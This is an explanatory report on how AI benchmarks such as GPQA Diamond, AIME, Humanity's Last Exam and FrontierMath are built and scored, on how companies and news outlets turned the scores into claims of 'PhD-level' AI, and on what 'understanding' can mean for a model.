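# From AI Test Scores to Claims of PhD-Level Understanding

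## The tests behind the claims and how they are scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a marking rule, that researchers use to compare AI models. Each question is called an item. A model's score is the share of items it answers correctly under a stated procedure, so a model with 150 right answers out of 200 scores 75%. The models discussed here are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text and reply to text with text.

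Comparisons of models once appeared mainly in academic papers but have largely moved to press releases and company blogs, where companies have called some of their scores "PhD-level". *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the announcements of 139 models that eleven developers released in 2025. It counts 231 different benchmarks, 63% of which were used by only one developer. The two featured by the most developers and in the most releases were AIME 2025, a set of problems from a school mathematics contest, and GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written by people who hold or are pursuing PhDs.

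Two other tests, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, come up repeatedly in claims about expert-level ability. All four tests largely follow a pattern that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026): the questions are text, the answers are easy to grade, and a human expert could do the task within several hours.

### One question, from prompt to mark

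The *GPQA* page of Inspect Evals, a public library of programs for running benchmarks, shows a GPQA-style physics question. Two quantum states have lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the test-taker must choose which of the listed energy differences would let an experimenter tell the two energies clearly apart.

- A: 10⁻⁴ eV
- B: 10⁻¹¹ eV
- C: 10⁻⁸ eV
- D: 10⁻⁹ eV

The electronvolt (eV) is a unit of energy that physicists use for single particles. Answering the item requires the energy–time uncertainty relation. A short-lived state has a spread of energies roughly ħ/τ wide, where τ is its lifetime and ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ eV·s. The spread is about 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ eV for the state that lasts 10⁻⁹ seconds and about 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ eV for the one that lasts 10⁻⁸ seconds. The two levels can be distinguished clearly only if the gap between them is larger than these spreads,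 and only option A is large enough. Physics students usually learn the relation in an early quantum mechanics course. The arithmetic takes one line, so an outsider's main difficulty is not knowing that the relation exists.

A testing program puts the item in a prompt, the text that the model receives. Inspect's prompt instructs the model to reply with only the word "ANSWER" and a letter. The program finds the letter in the reply and records a 1 if it matches the answer key and a 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average of these marks over all the items.

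Vals AI, a company that tests models, handles the same item slightly differently. According to its results page, *GPQA Diamond* (2026), Vals AI prompts the model to reason step by step before naming an option, then uses a search pattern to find the letter in the longer reply. The options are also in a different order, so the right answer is A in Inspect's version and C or D in the two versions that Vals AI prints.

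Under either procedure, the score depends only on the answer letter, so a lucky guess earns as much as a correct derivation. Sound physics earns nothing if the answer is in the wrong format. Epoch AI notes that a model that formats its answers badly can therefore score below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

### GPQA Diamond

David Rein and seven colleagues published GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in 2023. They wanted material for experiments on scalable oversight, not a ranking of commercial products. Scalable oversight is the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The questions had to be "Google-proof", with definite answers that specialists know but clever outsiders cannot find even with a search engine, so that an outsider could stand in for a human supervisor judging the output of a more knowledgeable system.

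GPQA's lead author described the work in a post on an NYU website. An expert wrote each question, and two other experts in the same field tried to answer it, with one round of revision between their attempts. Three skilled non-experts also tried it, spending more than 35 minutes per question on average. The experts earned almost $100 an hour, and the collection cost about $120,000. The human scores that companies quote for comparison come from these same validators' answers.

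This produced three nested sets of questions. *USA* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, lists 546 questions in the extended set, 448 in the main set and 198 in the Diamond set. Most announcements use the Diamond set. A question could enter it if both expert validators answered correctly, or if one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake. According to Vals AI, a question was excluded if more than one of the three non-experts answered it correctly.

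Baack and colleagues put the Diamond set at 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) counts 93 chemistry questions, 86 physics questions and 19 biology questions. A claim about a model's "PhD-level biology" based on this test therefore rests on 19 multiple-choice questions, each worth more than five percentage points of the biology score. The overall percentage can also hide large differences between subjects. When the same study tested the reasoning models of early 2025 (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer), all of them scored more than 25 points higher in physics than in chemistry or biology. The study suggested that many of the physics questions break down into simple mathematical steps, while the chemistry and biology questions depend more on knowledge of the field.

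Another difficulty is that the selection rule picks questions outsiders fail, and they can fail either because a question takes a lot of reasoning or because it depends on an obscure fact. Baack and colleagues object that the makers of "non-searchable" tests conflate the two. The energy-level item shows how this can happen, since it is hard only for someone who doesn't know the uncertainty relation.

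### Contest mathematics: AIME and the IMO

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for US high-school students. Each paper has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. There are two papers a year, so the AIME 2025 benchmark has 30 problems, each worth a little over three percentage points. A program can mark the answers by comparing numbers. A blind guess has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, compared with 1 in 4 on GPQA Diamond.

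AIME problems are hard for the students they are written for and require ingenuity, but they don't require university mathematics. A high AIME score is therefore good evidence of skill at school-contest problems, but it can't support a claim about people with doctorates without a separate argument.

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is also a contest for school students, but its contestants must write full proofs, which judges mark. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, the official judges graded AI systems' solutions by the same criteria as human ones.

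### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE, is larger and much broader than the other tests. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI organised it with nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes its 2,500 closed-ended questions, each of which has one fixed answer that a marker can check. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, biology and medicine 11%, and computer science and AI 10%. Physics, the humanities and social sciences, and a mixed "other" group make up 9% each, chemistry 7% and engineering 4%.

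About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options. The rest require a short exact answer, and around 14% of all questions include an image. One sample question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another requires a translation of an inscription in Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone. Because the same answer can take several forms, such as a decimal or a fraction, the organisers used a second language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to judge whether a reply matched the answer key.

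The organisers required contributors to try each question on several leading AI models of the time. A question went forward only if the models failed it or, on multiple-choice items, did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished test and its o1 model 8.0%. The paper acknowledges that these low scores were partly a result of the filtering, so they are not a neutral baseline for measuring later progress.

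The paper also states plainly that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI, comes closest of the four to the mathematics that researchers do. Its problems are new and unpublished. Epoch AI keeps almost all of them private, although OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, looked at some of the problems for Epoch AI and judged them to be "at a different level of difficulty from IMO problems".

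The current version of FrontierMath has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A typical problem would take a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest would take days. The model may reason at length and run code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. It receives one point if the answer is right and none if it is wrong. The model does not have to provide a proof, so problems far beyond olympiad level can be graded automatically, but a model that reaches the right answer by computation and a good guess earns the same point as one that could justify every step.

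Experts wrote the FrontierMath problems, but mistakes still got in. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more, together 42% of the original set. Earlier FrontierMath scores therefore come from a noticeably different test.

### Where the scores stand in late 2026

When GPQA appeared in 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored at best 39% on the 448 questions of the main set, according to *GPQA*, a summary of the original paper. Guessing would have scored 25%. By autumn 2026, the best scores on the Diamond set were 95% to 96%. Vals AI ranked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on September 1, with 95.45%, or 189 of 198 questions. Artificial Analysis, another company that tests models independently, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page. The 2023 and 2026 scores come from different sets of questions, so the difference doesn't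 measure progress exactly, but it is far too large for the change of set to explain.

GPQA Diamond is saturated, meaning that the leading models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. On Vals AI's list, 26 models score above 90%, and the top ten are within 2.3 percentage points of one another, a difference of four or five questions. In an Inspect Evals run, one model scored 92.9% with a standard error (a measure of how far chance might move the result) of 1.8 points. The order of the top ten is therefore weak evidence of which model knows more science.

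Flawed questions may explain part of the remaining gap. In the NYU post, GPQA's lead author roughly estimated the share of sound questions from how often experts agreed with the question writers, which was 74% for the whole collection. For the Diamond set, which has a stricter filter, he put the share between 74% and 100% and guessed that it was near the top of that range. Once a model can answer all the sound questions, it can raise its score further only by reproducing the writers' mistakes. Gemini, at 95.45%, missed nine questions, and the answer key may be wrong on some of them.

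Both testing companies have retired GPQA Diamond from their main rankings. Vals AI has archived it and no longer runs it on new models. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its Intelligence Index, a combined ranking of models, on September 4, and called it "an exceptional scientific reasoning evaluation that has now been saturated". The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists it as a legacy evaluation, along with AIME 2025.

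Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, also leaves little room for higher scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives the model's score on it as 98%. Humanity's Last Exam has remained difficult for longer. In summer 2026 the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page was 55.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Artificial Analysis still uses 1,000 of the exam's questions in its current index.

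## What AI companies claimed and how the news reported it

In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, predicted that the company's AI would reach "PhD-level intelligence" (Fortune, 2025). Three months later OpenAI reported a test result in similar terms, and by the end of 2025 Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had made comparable claims about their own models. One of these claims is about accuracy on a single named test, while others extend to every subject or to expertise in general. The companies mostly cited the same few benchmarks as support.

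### OpenAI's o1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In the first paragraph of *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company wrote that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy on a benchmark of physics, biology, and chemistry problems", and named the benchmark as GPQA. This claim is fairly narrow because it concerns accuracy on one test, and OpenAI had recruited experts with PhDs to answer the same questions for comparison. Further down, OpenAI cautioned that the result did not make o1 "more capable than a PhD in all respects", but meant only that it was better at some problems a person with a PhD would be expected to solve.

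o1's accuracy varied greatly between subjects. The table below shows its single-attempt scores, from an appendix to the post, which measure accuracy when the model answers each question once. It also lists the number of GPQA Diamond questions in each subject and the scores of GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous leading model. The last column is o1's error rate multiplied by the number of questions.

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1 | Questions o1 missed (approx.) |
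|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5% | 92.8% | 6 |
| Biology | 19 | 61.6% | 69.2% | 6 |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2% | 64.7% | 33 |
| All | 198 | 50.6% | 77.3% | 45 |

Nearly three-quarters of o1's errors were in chemistry, where it got about one question in three wrong. In biology, it beat GPT-4o by 7.6 percentage points, or between one and two questions. The overall score of 77.3% doesn't represent its performance in any of the three subjects well. The appendix lists no human scores by subject, so readers could not tell whether o1 had beaten the PhD chemists in chemistry or had scored below them and made up the difference in physics.

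The model the public could use that day was an early version, o1-preview, which scored 73.3% on a single attempt. OpenAI also reported consensus scores, for which it sampled 64 answers to each question and submitted the most common one. On that measure o1-preview, supposedly the weaker model, scored 78.3% and o1 scored 78.0%, a difference of less than one question.

In the same opening paragraph, OpenAI also placed o1 "among the top 500 students in the US" on AIME, the school mathematics contest. It based this ranking on a score of 13.9 out of 15, for which o1 produced 1,000 answers to each problem and a separately trained scoring function chose among them. With one answer per problem, o1 averaged 11.1. The post describes the procedure later, but a reader of the first paragraph would naturally assume that o1 had taken the contest as the students did.

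### Grok 4

Musk presented xAI's Grok 4 in a livestream on July 9, 2025. According to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), he first called the model "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously". A few minutes later he called it "Ph.D. level in everything", and a minute after that "better than Ph.D. level".

Musk also made a more careful version of the claim, reported in PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025). "With respect to academic questions", he said, Grok 4 was "better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions". He conceded that it might at times lack common sense and had not yet invented new technologies or discovered new physics, though he thought this was "just a matter of time".

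The main test result at the launch came from Humanity's Last Exam. Engadget reported that Grok 4 solved around 40% of its problems and that Grok 4 Heavy, a version in which several AI agents work together, solved over 50%. These were impressive scores for the time, on an exam so broad that a specialist in one field would probably fail most of it. But Musk's comparison was for "every subject, no exceptions". To support it, xAI would have needed both Grok's score and a specialist's score in each subject, and neither can be worked out from Grok's average over more than a hundred subjects.

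Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reported that Musk also claimed perfect SAT scores and near-perfect GRE results in every subject for Grok 4. The SAT and GRE are American admissions tests for undergraduate and graduate study. People take the GRE before they begin a doctorate, so a near-perfect result is little evidence of what they know when they finish.

News outlets differed on whether to include Musk's phrase about academic questions. R&D World kept it when quoting the sentence. Engadget left it out but included his admission about common sense. TheWrap's *Musk Debuts New 'Superhuman' Grok 4 AI Update* opened with "better than PhD level at everything". The broader wording came from Musk, who had said "in everything" himself. He had made several claims of different strength within an hour, and an outlet could quote the strongest accurately.

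Much of this coverage was hostile in other respects. Grok had posted antisemitic messages the day before the launch, and TheWrap noted in its headline that Musk did not mention them, but its report still repeated the claim about PhDs. The technology site Ars Technica challenged such claims more directly, writing that it had looked at earlier claims of "PhD-level" AI and found them "generally specious marketing talk" (quoted in a blog post by Greenhalgh, 2025). Greenhalgh objects to the comparison itself, arguing that a PhD should certify a commitment to producing knowledge rather than a stock of it.

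### GPT-5

A month later OpenAI launched GPT-5. BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* reports on a briefing that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, gave before the launch. He said GPT-3 had "sort of felt" to him like talking to a high-school student, and GPT-4 like talking to a college student. GPT-5 was the first model that seemed to him like "an expert in any topic, like a PhD-level expert". At the announcement he called it "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything", according to Victor Tangermann's *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*, an article on the news site Futurism.

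Altman was describing what conversation with the chatbot felt like, and he cited no test in either remark. OpenAI used similar language in its written announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). It promised "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" and wrote, in a passage about tone, that using the chatbot should feel "like chatting with a helpful friend with PhD‑level intelligence".

The announcement reported that GPT-5 scored 94.6% on AIME 2025, a school mathematics contest, and 88.4% on GPQA. The GPQA score came from GPT-5 pro, a version that uses more computing time per answer and was available only to subscribers on certain plans. The announcement's phrase "in everyone's hands" referred to a different version, and free users who reached their usage limit were switched to a smaller model.

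OpenAI also compared GPT-5 with experts on workplace tasks, which is a more direct test of expertise than either exam. On an internal benchmark of tasks from over 40 occupations, including law, logistics, sales and engineering, GPT-5 was "comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases". In December 2025 OpenAI published results from GDPval, its benchmark of difficult professional tasks, and Fortune reported that GPT-5 had met or exceeded expert performance 38.8% of the time. The newer GPT-5.2 did so 70.9% of the time. These results count heavily against describing GPT-5 as "an expert in anything" in August, but they don't refute a claim about PhDs in physics, because the tasks are not doctoral science. The improvement in GPT-5.2 also shows how quickly such a description can become more accurate.

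The BBC put "PhD level" in quotation marks in its headline and attributed the claim to OpenAI. But the article's first sentence turned Altman's remark about how the chatbot felt to use into a statement that it "can provide PhD-level expertise". The article mentions no benchmark, so readers could not see what evidence the company had.

The article included skeptical views. Carissa Véliz, a professor at the Institute for Ethics in AI, suggested that the launch might be "mostly marketing" by an industry that had yet to become very profitable. The BBC's own AI correspondent, Marc Cieslak, had tried the model and thought it "more like an evolution than revolution". Véliz offered a motive for exaggeration, and Cieslak gave a general impression of the product. Neither addressed whether anyone had compared GPT-5 with people who hold PhDs and what the comparison had found, which is what a reader would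 most want to know.

### Hassabis's objection and Google's own wording

In September 2025, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, was asked at a summit held by the podcast *All-In* what still stood in the way of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is a hypothetical AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence generally. According to Tangermann, Hassabis said that some competitors described current systems as "PhD intelligences", and added, "I think that's nonsense". He said the systems had "some capabilities that are PhD level" but were not capable in general.

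His first reason was that a chatbot could still make mistakes in "high school maths and simple counting" if someone put the question in a certain way. His second was that it could not notice a pattern in one subject and apply it in another, as great scientists do. The first reason is a good objection to Altman's comparison with stages of education. Someone with a doctorate in physics can reliably count and do school algebra, because the degree comes after years of both. A model, however, can score highly on graduate-level questions without the easier skills that people learn first.

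Sceptical reports can also exaggerate their sources. Futurism covered Hassabis's remarks under a headline that OpenAI "Is Lying" about having PhD-level AI, but in the words Tangermann quotes, Hassabis named no company and accused nobody of lying.

Two months later, on November 18, Google released Gemini 3. In the announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, wrote on behalf of the Gemini team that Gemini 3 Pro "demonstrates PhD-level reasoning with top scores on Humanity's Last Exam" (37.5% without tools) and GPQA Diamond (91.9%).

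The two statements can be reconciled. In September Hassabis had allowed that some capabilities were at PhD level, and reasoning might be one of them. Gemini 3 was also newer and stronger than the models he had been discussing, and the "great" scientists he had in mind set a higher standard than the average PhD. But in September he distinguished particular capabilities from capability in general, while the November post attributes PhD-level "reasoning" to the model without saying what the reasoning is about. A few lines later, after listing more scores, the post concludes that the model can solve complex problems in "a vast array of topics" with "a high degree of reliability". A model that scores 37.5% on an exam has failed to answer most of the questions correctly, so the score is poor evidence of reliability even if it is the best available.

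### One score in three texts

The 37.5% score makes it possible to follow a claim from the makers of a test to a company and then to a newspaper.

In the original *Humanity's Last Exam* paper, from early 2025, Long Phan, Alice Gatti and their colleagues wrote that high accuracy on their test would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions and a command of cutting-edge science, but would not by itself suggest an ability to do independent research or "artificial general intelligence". They described the exam as a test of structured academic problems rather than open-ended research or creative problem-solving.

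Google's sentence keeps none of these. Phan and colleagues required high accuracy, but Google cited a "top" score, which means only that the model scored higher than other models. Gemini 3 Pro had the top score while getting most of the test wrong. Google also replaced "performance" on closed-ended questions with "reasoning", which removed the restriction to such questions, and it omitted the exclusion entirely. In the post, Google calls the release "another big step on the path toward AGI". Google did keep the important detail that the model had used no tools such as web search.

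The Independent's headline *New Google AI posts top marks in 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2025) is accurate if "top marks" means the highest marks so far, but many British readers would take the phrase to mean nearly full marks. The line beneath it describes the release as "marking the closest we have come to superintelligence", and the article begins by calling the exam "a benchmark test designed to identify artificial superintelligence". Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field. The newspaper's description contradicts the exam's makers, who had said that even a high score would not suggest AGI, which is a lower standard.

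The Independent also left out the words about tools when it called Gemini's 37.5% a "new record score". The score was a record only under particular conditions. xAI had announced about 40% for Grok 4 and over 50% for its Heavy version in July, so the claim is wrong unless those conditions are stated.

Other parts of the article are better. The second paragraph gives the score and describes the exam much more fairly, as a test of whether AI can reason at the frontier of academic knowledge. The third attributes the phrase "PhD-level reasoning" to Google. A reader who got past the opening could work out that the model had failed most of the exam, but someone who read only the headline and the line below it could not.

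Academic critics have also shortened the original sentence. Jason Branford and Angelie Kraft, who study the ethics and politics of AI evaluation, quote it in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) as an example of how test-makers encourage myths about human-like AI. They include the restriction to closed-ended questions but leave out the next clause, about research and AGI. With that clause included, the sentence is a weak example of the problem they describe.

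### Claims for the models of 2026

AI companies relied less on comparisons with PhDs in their 2026 launches. When Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 in July, he called it "an Opus-class model", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Opus is a family of models from Anthropic, a rival company, and any customer with access to both products can check the comparison.

OpenAI made a larger claim, about AGI, when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. Reports of the launch used the phrase "AGI era" in their headlines, including International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) and Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the AGI claim had "taken most of the attention", ahead of the model's test results. OpenAI's announcement led with tests such as FrontierMath and the abstract-reasoning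 benchmark ARC-AGI-3, and listed GPQA Diamond (96.0%) and Humanity's Last Exam (59.1% without tools) much further down, in a table of academic results.

"AGI" is a broader term than "PhD-level" and has no settled test, so claims about it are even harder to check. But some of the evidence companies offered in 2026 was much stronger. OpenAI published new results on the gaps between prime numbers with the Astra announcement. Google Research reported in *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) that its Gemini Deep Think system, working with mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists, had "solved expert-level open research problems". A solution to an open problem is better evidence of expert ability than an exam score, since nobody had the answer beforehand and specialists can examine the argument. When people and a model work together, readers also need to know what each contributed.

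### Which tests companies put in their announcements

The cases above are prominent and might be unusual. The audit by Baack and two colleagues, published in May 2026, shows more generally how companies present test results. They chose the eleven developers by their places in a public chatbot ranking and in Stanford University's annual AI Index. Seven are American or European and four are Chinese. The researchers recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned in each model's main announcement. Of the 139 announcements, 112 mentioned at least one.

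In the audit, 63.2% of benchmarks were used by only one developer, and 38.5% were used for only one model. This limited overlap makes it difficult to compare products from announcements alone. It also usually gives a company room to choose tests on which its model does well, although the audit does not establish how often companies choose for that reason. Some of the variety must reflect differences between products, since a model that handles images needs tests that a text-only model does not.

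To rank benchmarks by popularity, the researchers multiplied the number of developers that used a test by the number of models it appeared with, then took the square root. A test that one developer features for 16 models gets √(1 × 16) = 4, whereas a test that eight developers feature for the same number of models gets √(8 × 16), or about 11.3. This keeps a company with many releases from dominating the list. AIME 2025 came first, appearing in 46.8% of the announcements analysed. GPQA Diamond came second overall, but first among Western developers and eighth among Chinese developers. The paper's discussion is slightly inconsistent with this ranking, because it calls GPQA Diamond the most frequently featured benchmark in the data.

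Companies also gave the same test different labels. The clearest example is LiveCodeBench, which its makers describe as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under "reasoning", and xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence" between releases. Some relabelling is defensible, since programming problems require reasoning. But if companies can change the label while the questions stay the same, readers cannot learn from the label what the model did. The phrase "PhD-level reasoning" has the same weakness when the evidence for it is a set of multiple-choice questions.

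Published criticism appears to have had little effect on these choices. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with peer-reviewed research. More than 60% of the year's mentions of the exam in model announcements came after that report. Companies have also increasingly tested their models on benchmarks they helped create. The audit found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used for its own models. OpenAI featured ten of its own.

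Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements work as "narrative devices" that help companies tell a story of progress. Their counts support part of this by showing that companies choose benchmarks inconsistently and label them loosely, but counting announcements cannot establish what a company intended or what readers understood.

The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. It covers one year, so it can't establish long-term trends. It leaves out model cards, the more technical documents in which developers often report further results and safety tests. The authors read closely only five of the general-knowledge benchmarks. A single author assigned each benchmark to a category and the others reviewed the assignments, so nobody measured how often independent judges would have agreed. This affects the findings about types of ability, such as the share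 of popular tests that cover mathematics, but not the simple counts, including the 63.2%. The paper discloses that one of its three authors had previously worked for Google DeepMind.

### How far news coverage repeats company claims

Research findings on news coverage of AI are mixed. Baack and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, published by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, which found that coverage "tends to be led by industry sources". Nielsen argued that reporters often contribute to hype by taking claims about what the technology can do at face value.

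João Magalhães and Rik Smit reached a less critical conclusion in *Less Hype, More Drama* (2026), which Baack and colleagues also summarise. They closely read AI coverage in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. They argue that the coverage does not necessarily feed hype. In their reading, it presents a large effect of AI on society as inevitable, but the direction of that effect as open to dispute.

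The two findings are compatible. An article can take its news from a company and still quote people who doubt that the result will be good, as the BBC's report on GPT-5 did. The three newspapers are large national titles that can afford specialist reporters, so their coverage may be more careful than the quick launch-day reports where many people first hear about a new model. A newspaper might also give plenty of space to critics of where the AI industry is heading without examining what a test measured or explaining that a "PhD-level" score came from 198 multiple-choice questions.

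Branford and Kraft are more severe, arguing that benchmarks turn a limited technical performance into "public evidence" of something like reasoning, and that journalists who report the scores help to spread that interpretation. They also think claims of human-like reasoning deserve suspicion because the companies making them profit from them. Their argument is a philosophical one about power in AI research, and it cites one article on the role of journalists, a 2023 Forbes piece about GPT-4 and the American bar exam. The launch reports described above partly fit this argument. TheWrap and The Independent made claims that were stronger or broader than the evidence could support, but R&D World kept Musk's qualifier, and Ars Technica had already examined and rejected the phrase "PhD-level". These few articles show that each kind of reporting happens, but finding out how often would require a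 systematic sample of launch coverage, with each report checked against the company's announcement and the test behind it.

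## What "PhD-level" and "understanding" can mean

A claim that a model is "PhD-level" can be true in one sense and false in another. The table below lists four meanings, from weakest to strongest, and applies each to an imaginary model. This model answers 182 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly (92%) but cannot identify which of two experiments is more worth running.

| Meaning of "PhD-level" | True of the imaginary model? | Reason |
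|---|---|---|
| It answers questions that PhDs wrote | Yes | It gets 182 of them right |
| It scores as high as PhDs on one test | Yes, if PhDs score 92% or less under similar conditions | Only the two scores matter |
| It does most of what a PhD does in one field | Not in an experimental science | Choosing experiments is central to the job |
| It does so in every field | No | One field where it falls short is enough |

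In its weakest sense, "PhD-level" describes only who wrote the questions, so it sets almost no standard for the model. GPT-4 met that standard in 2023. Matching PhDs on a whole test is a real achievement, and the imaginary model's trouble with experiments doesn't diminish that achievement.

Whether the model does "most of what a PhD does" depends partly on how one counts. A biologist with a doctorate also reads papers, analyses data, writes and teaches, and the imaginary model might do all of these well. But the choice of experiment decides whether the rest of the work is worth doing, so counting tasks would understate the gap. *pAI/MSc* (2026), which describes an AI system for research in machine-learning theory, makes the related point that a system can score well on GPQA and still fail to produce a coherent, properly evidenced paper, while one that produces good papers can be narrow in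 its scientific reasoning.

No human can do PhD-level work in every field. GPQA Diamond covers three subjects, so even a perfect score on it could not show that a model can.

### Fortnow's definition

In the blog post *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (Computational Complexity, 2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow defined PhD-level intelligence as the ability to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in the field. His definition falls between success on one test and competence in the whole job. Knowledge matters less to him, since anyone can look things up. Many doctoral programmes already test the ability to understand papers in an oral exam, where candidates answer questions about a list of papers they received in advance.

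Fortnow tried a version of this exam on GPT-5, using two recent papers about Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes through a network. One paper showed that the algorithm was optimal and the other that it was not, so a good candidate would need to explain how both could be right. He found the answers more technical than he would have liked but thought GPT-5 would probably have passed. This was an informal trial by one examiner, with no students for comparison, but it was closer to a PhD's work than a multiple-choice test is.

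The imaginary model might pass too, since someone can follow a paper without knowing which experiment should come next. Fortnow deliberately left original research out of his definition, noting that a PhD requires it and that language models mostly hadn't managed it yet. One of his readers wanted a stricter test, in which the model would take a published paper, ask clarifying questions as a bright student might, and then write a paper with a more general theorem. That test would have excluded most models in September 2025, but it is a much less obvious threshold now that AI systems have solved major open problems in mathematics.

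### Five meanings of "understanding"

Fortnow's definition depends on the word "understand", which he admitted is hard to define for humans, let alone machines. The word has at least five meanings. The earlier energy-level question, about two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, can illustrate all of them.

The least demanding meaning of "understanding" is that the model gives the correct answer, 10⁻⁴ eV. A more demanding one is that its answers stay correct when someone rewords the question or changes the case. In the original question, the correct answer is also the largest option, so a model could succeed by always choosing the largest gap. If the shorter lifetime were 10⁻¹² seconds, that state's energy spread would be about 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ eV, and a gap of 10⁻⁴ eV would be too small. Such checks are worthwhile because AI systems can be markedly sensitive to small changes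 that nobody designed to trick them, as *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, notes.

Understanding can also mean using a concept consistently. A model that understood the relation between lifetime and energy in this sense would apply it to other short-lived states, recognise when someone else misapplies it, and not contradict itself. Or understanding can mean being able to explain the concept to others. A model could repeat a textbook explanation, so the best test is whether it can find and correct a particular student's mistake.

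In the most demanding sense, "understanding" means that the program contains a representation of lifetimes, energies and the relation between them, and uses it to produce its answers. Exam answers are only indirect evidence of this, because different internal processes can lead to the same answer, so researchers would also have to study what happens inside the program.

The imaginary model's 92% shows only that it gives correct answers. Its failure with experiments doesn't settle the other four questions, because a model could understand the physics in every sense and still not know what the field needs to find out next. The AI researcher Sébastien Bubeck described a weakness of this kind in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026). He said that current models don't understand why "we're doing what we're doing", because they have no broader research agenda.

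### The Potemkin study

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between models' ability to explain a concept and their ability to use it. The title refers to Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

They began with a theory of why exams work for people. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that assigns 1 to every example it treats as valid and 0 to the rest. The correct interpretation of "haiku", *f\**, assigns 1 to all haikus and 0 to everything else. People hold only a limited number of wrong interpretations. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for instance, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore choose a small "keystone" set of questions that nobody with a wrong interpretation would answer entirely correctly.

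A model has Potemkin understanding if it answers all the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation differs from *f\**. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that human exams are valid for models if models can misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people and in no others. A weaker condition would also be enough, namely that every mistaken interpretation a model might hold differs from *f\** on at least one keystone question. Examiners could try to meet this condition by studying how models go wrong and writing questions to catch those errors.

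For the main experiment, the researchers chose 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias. Seven models defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to decide whether examples fitted the concept, write their own examples, and edit examples to fit or not fit. Economics PhD students wrote the game-theory examples, and behavioural scientists labelled posts from an internet forum for signs of psychological bias. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

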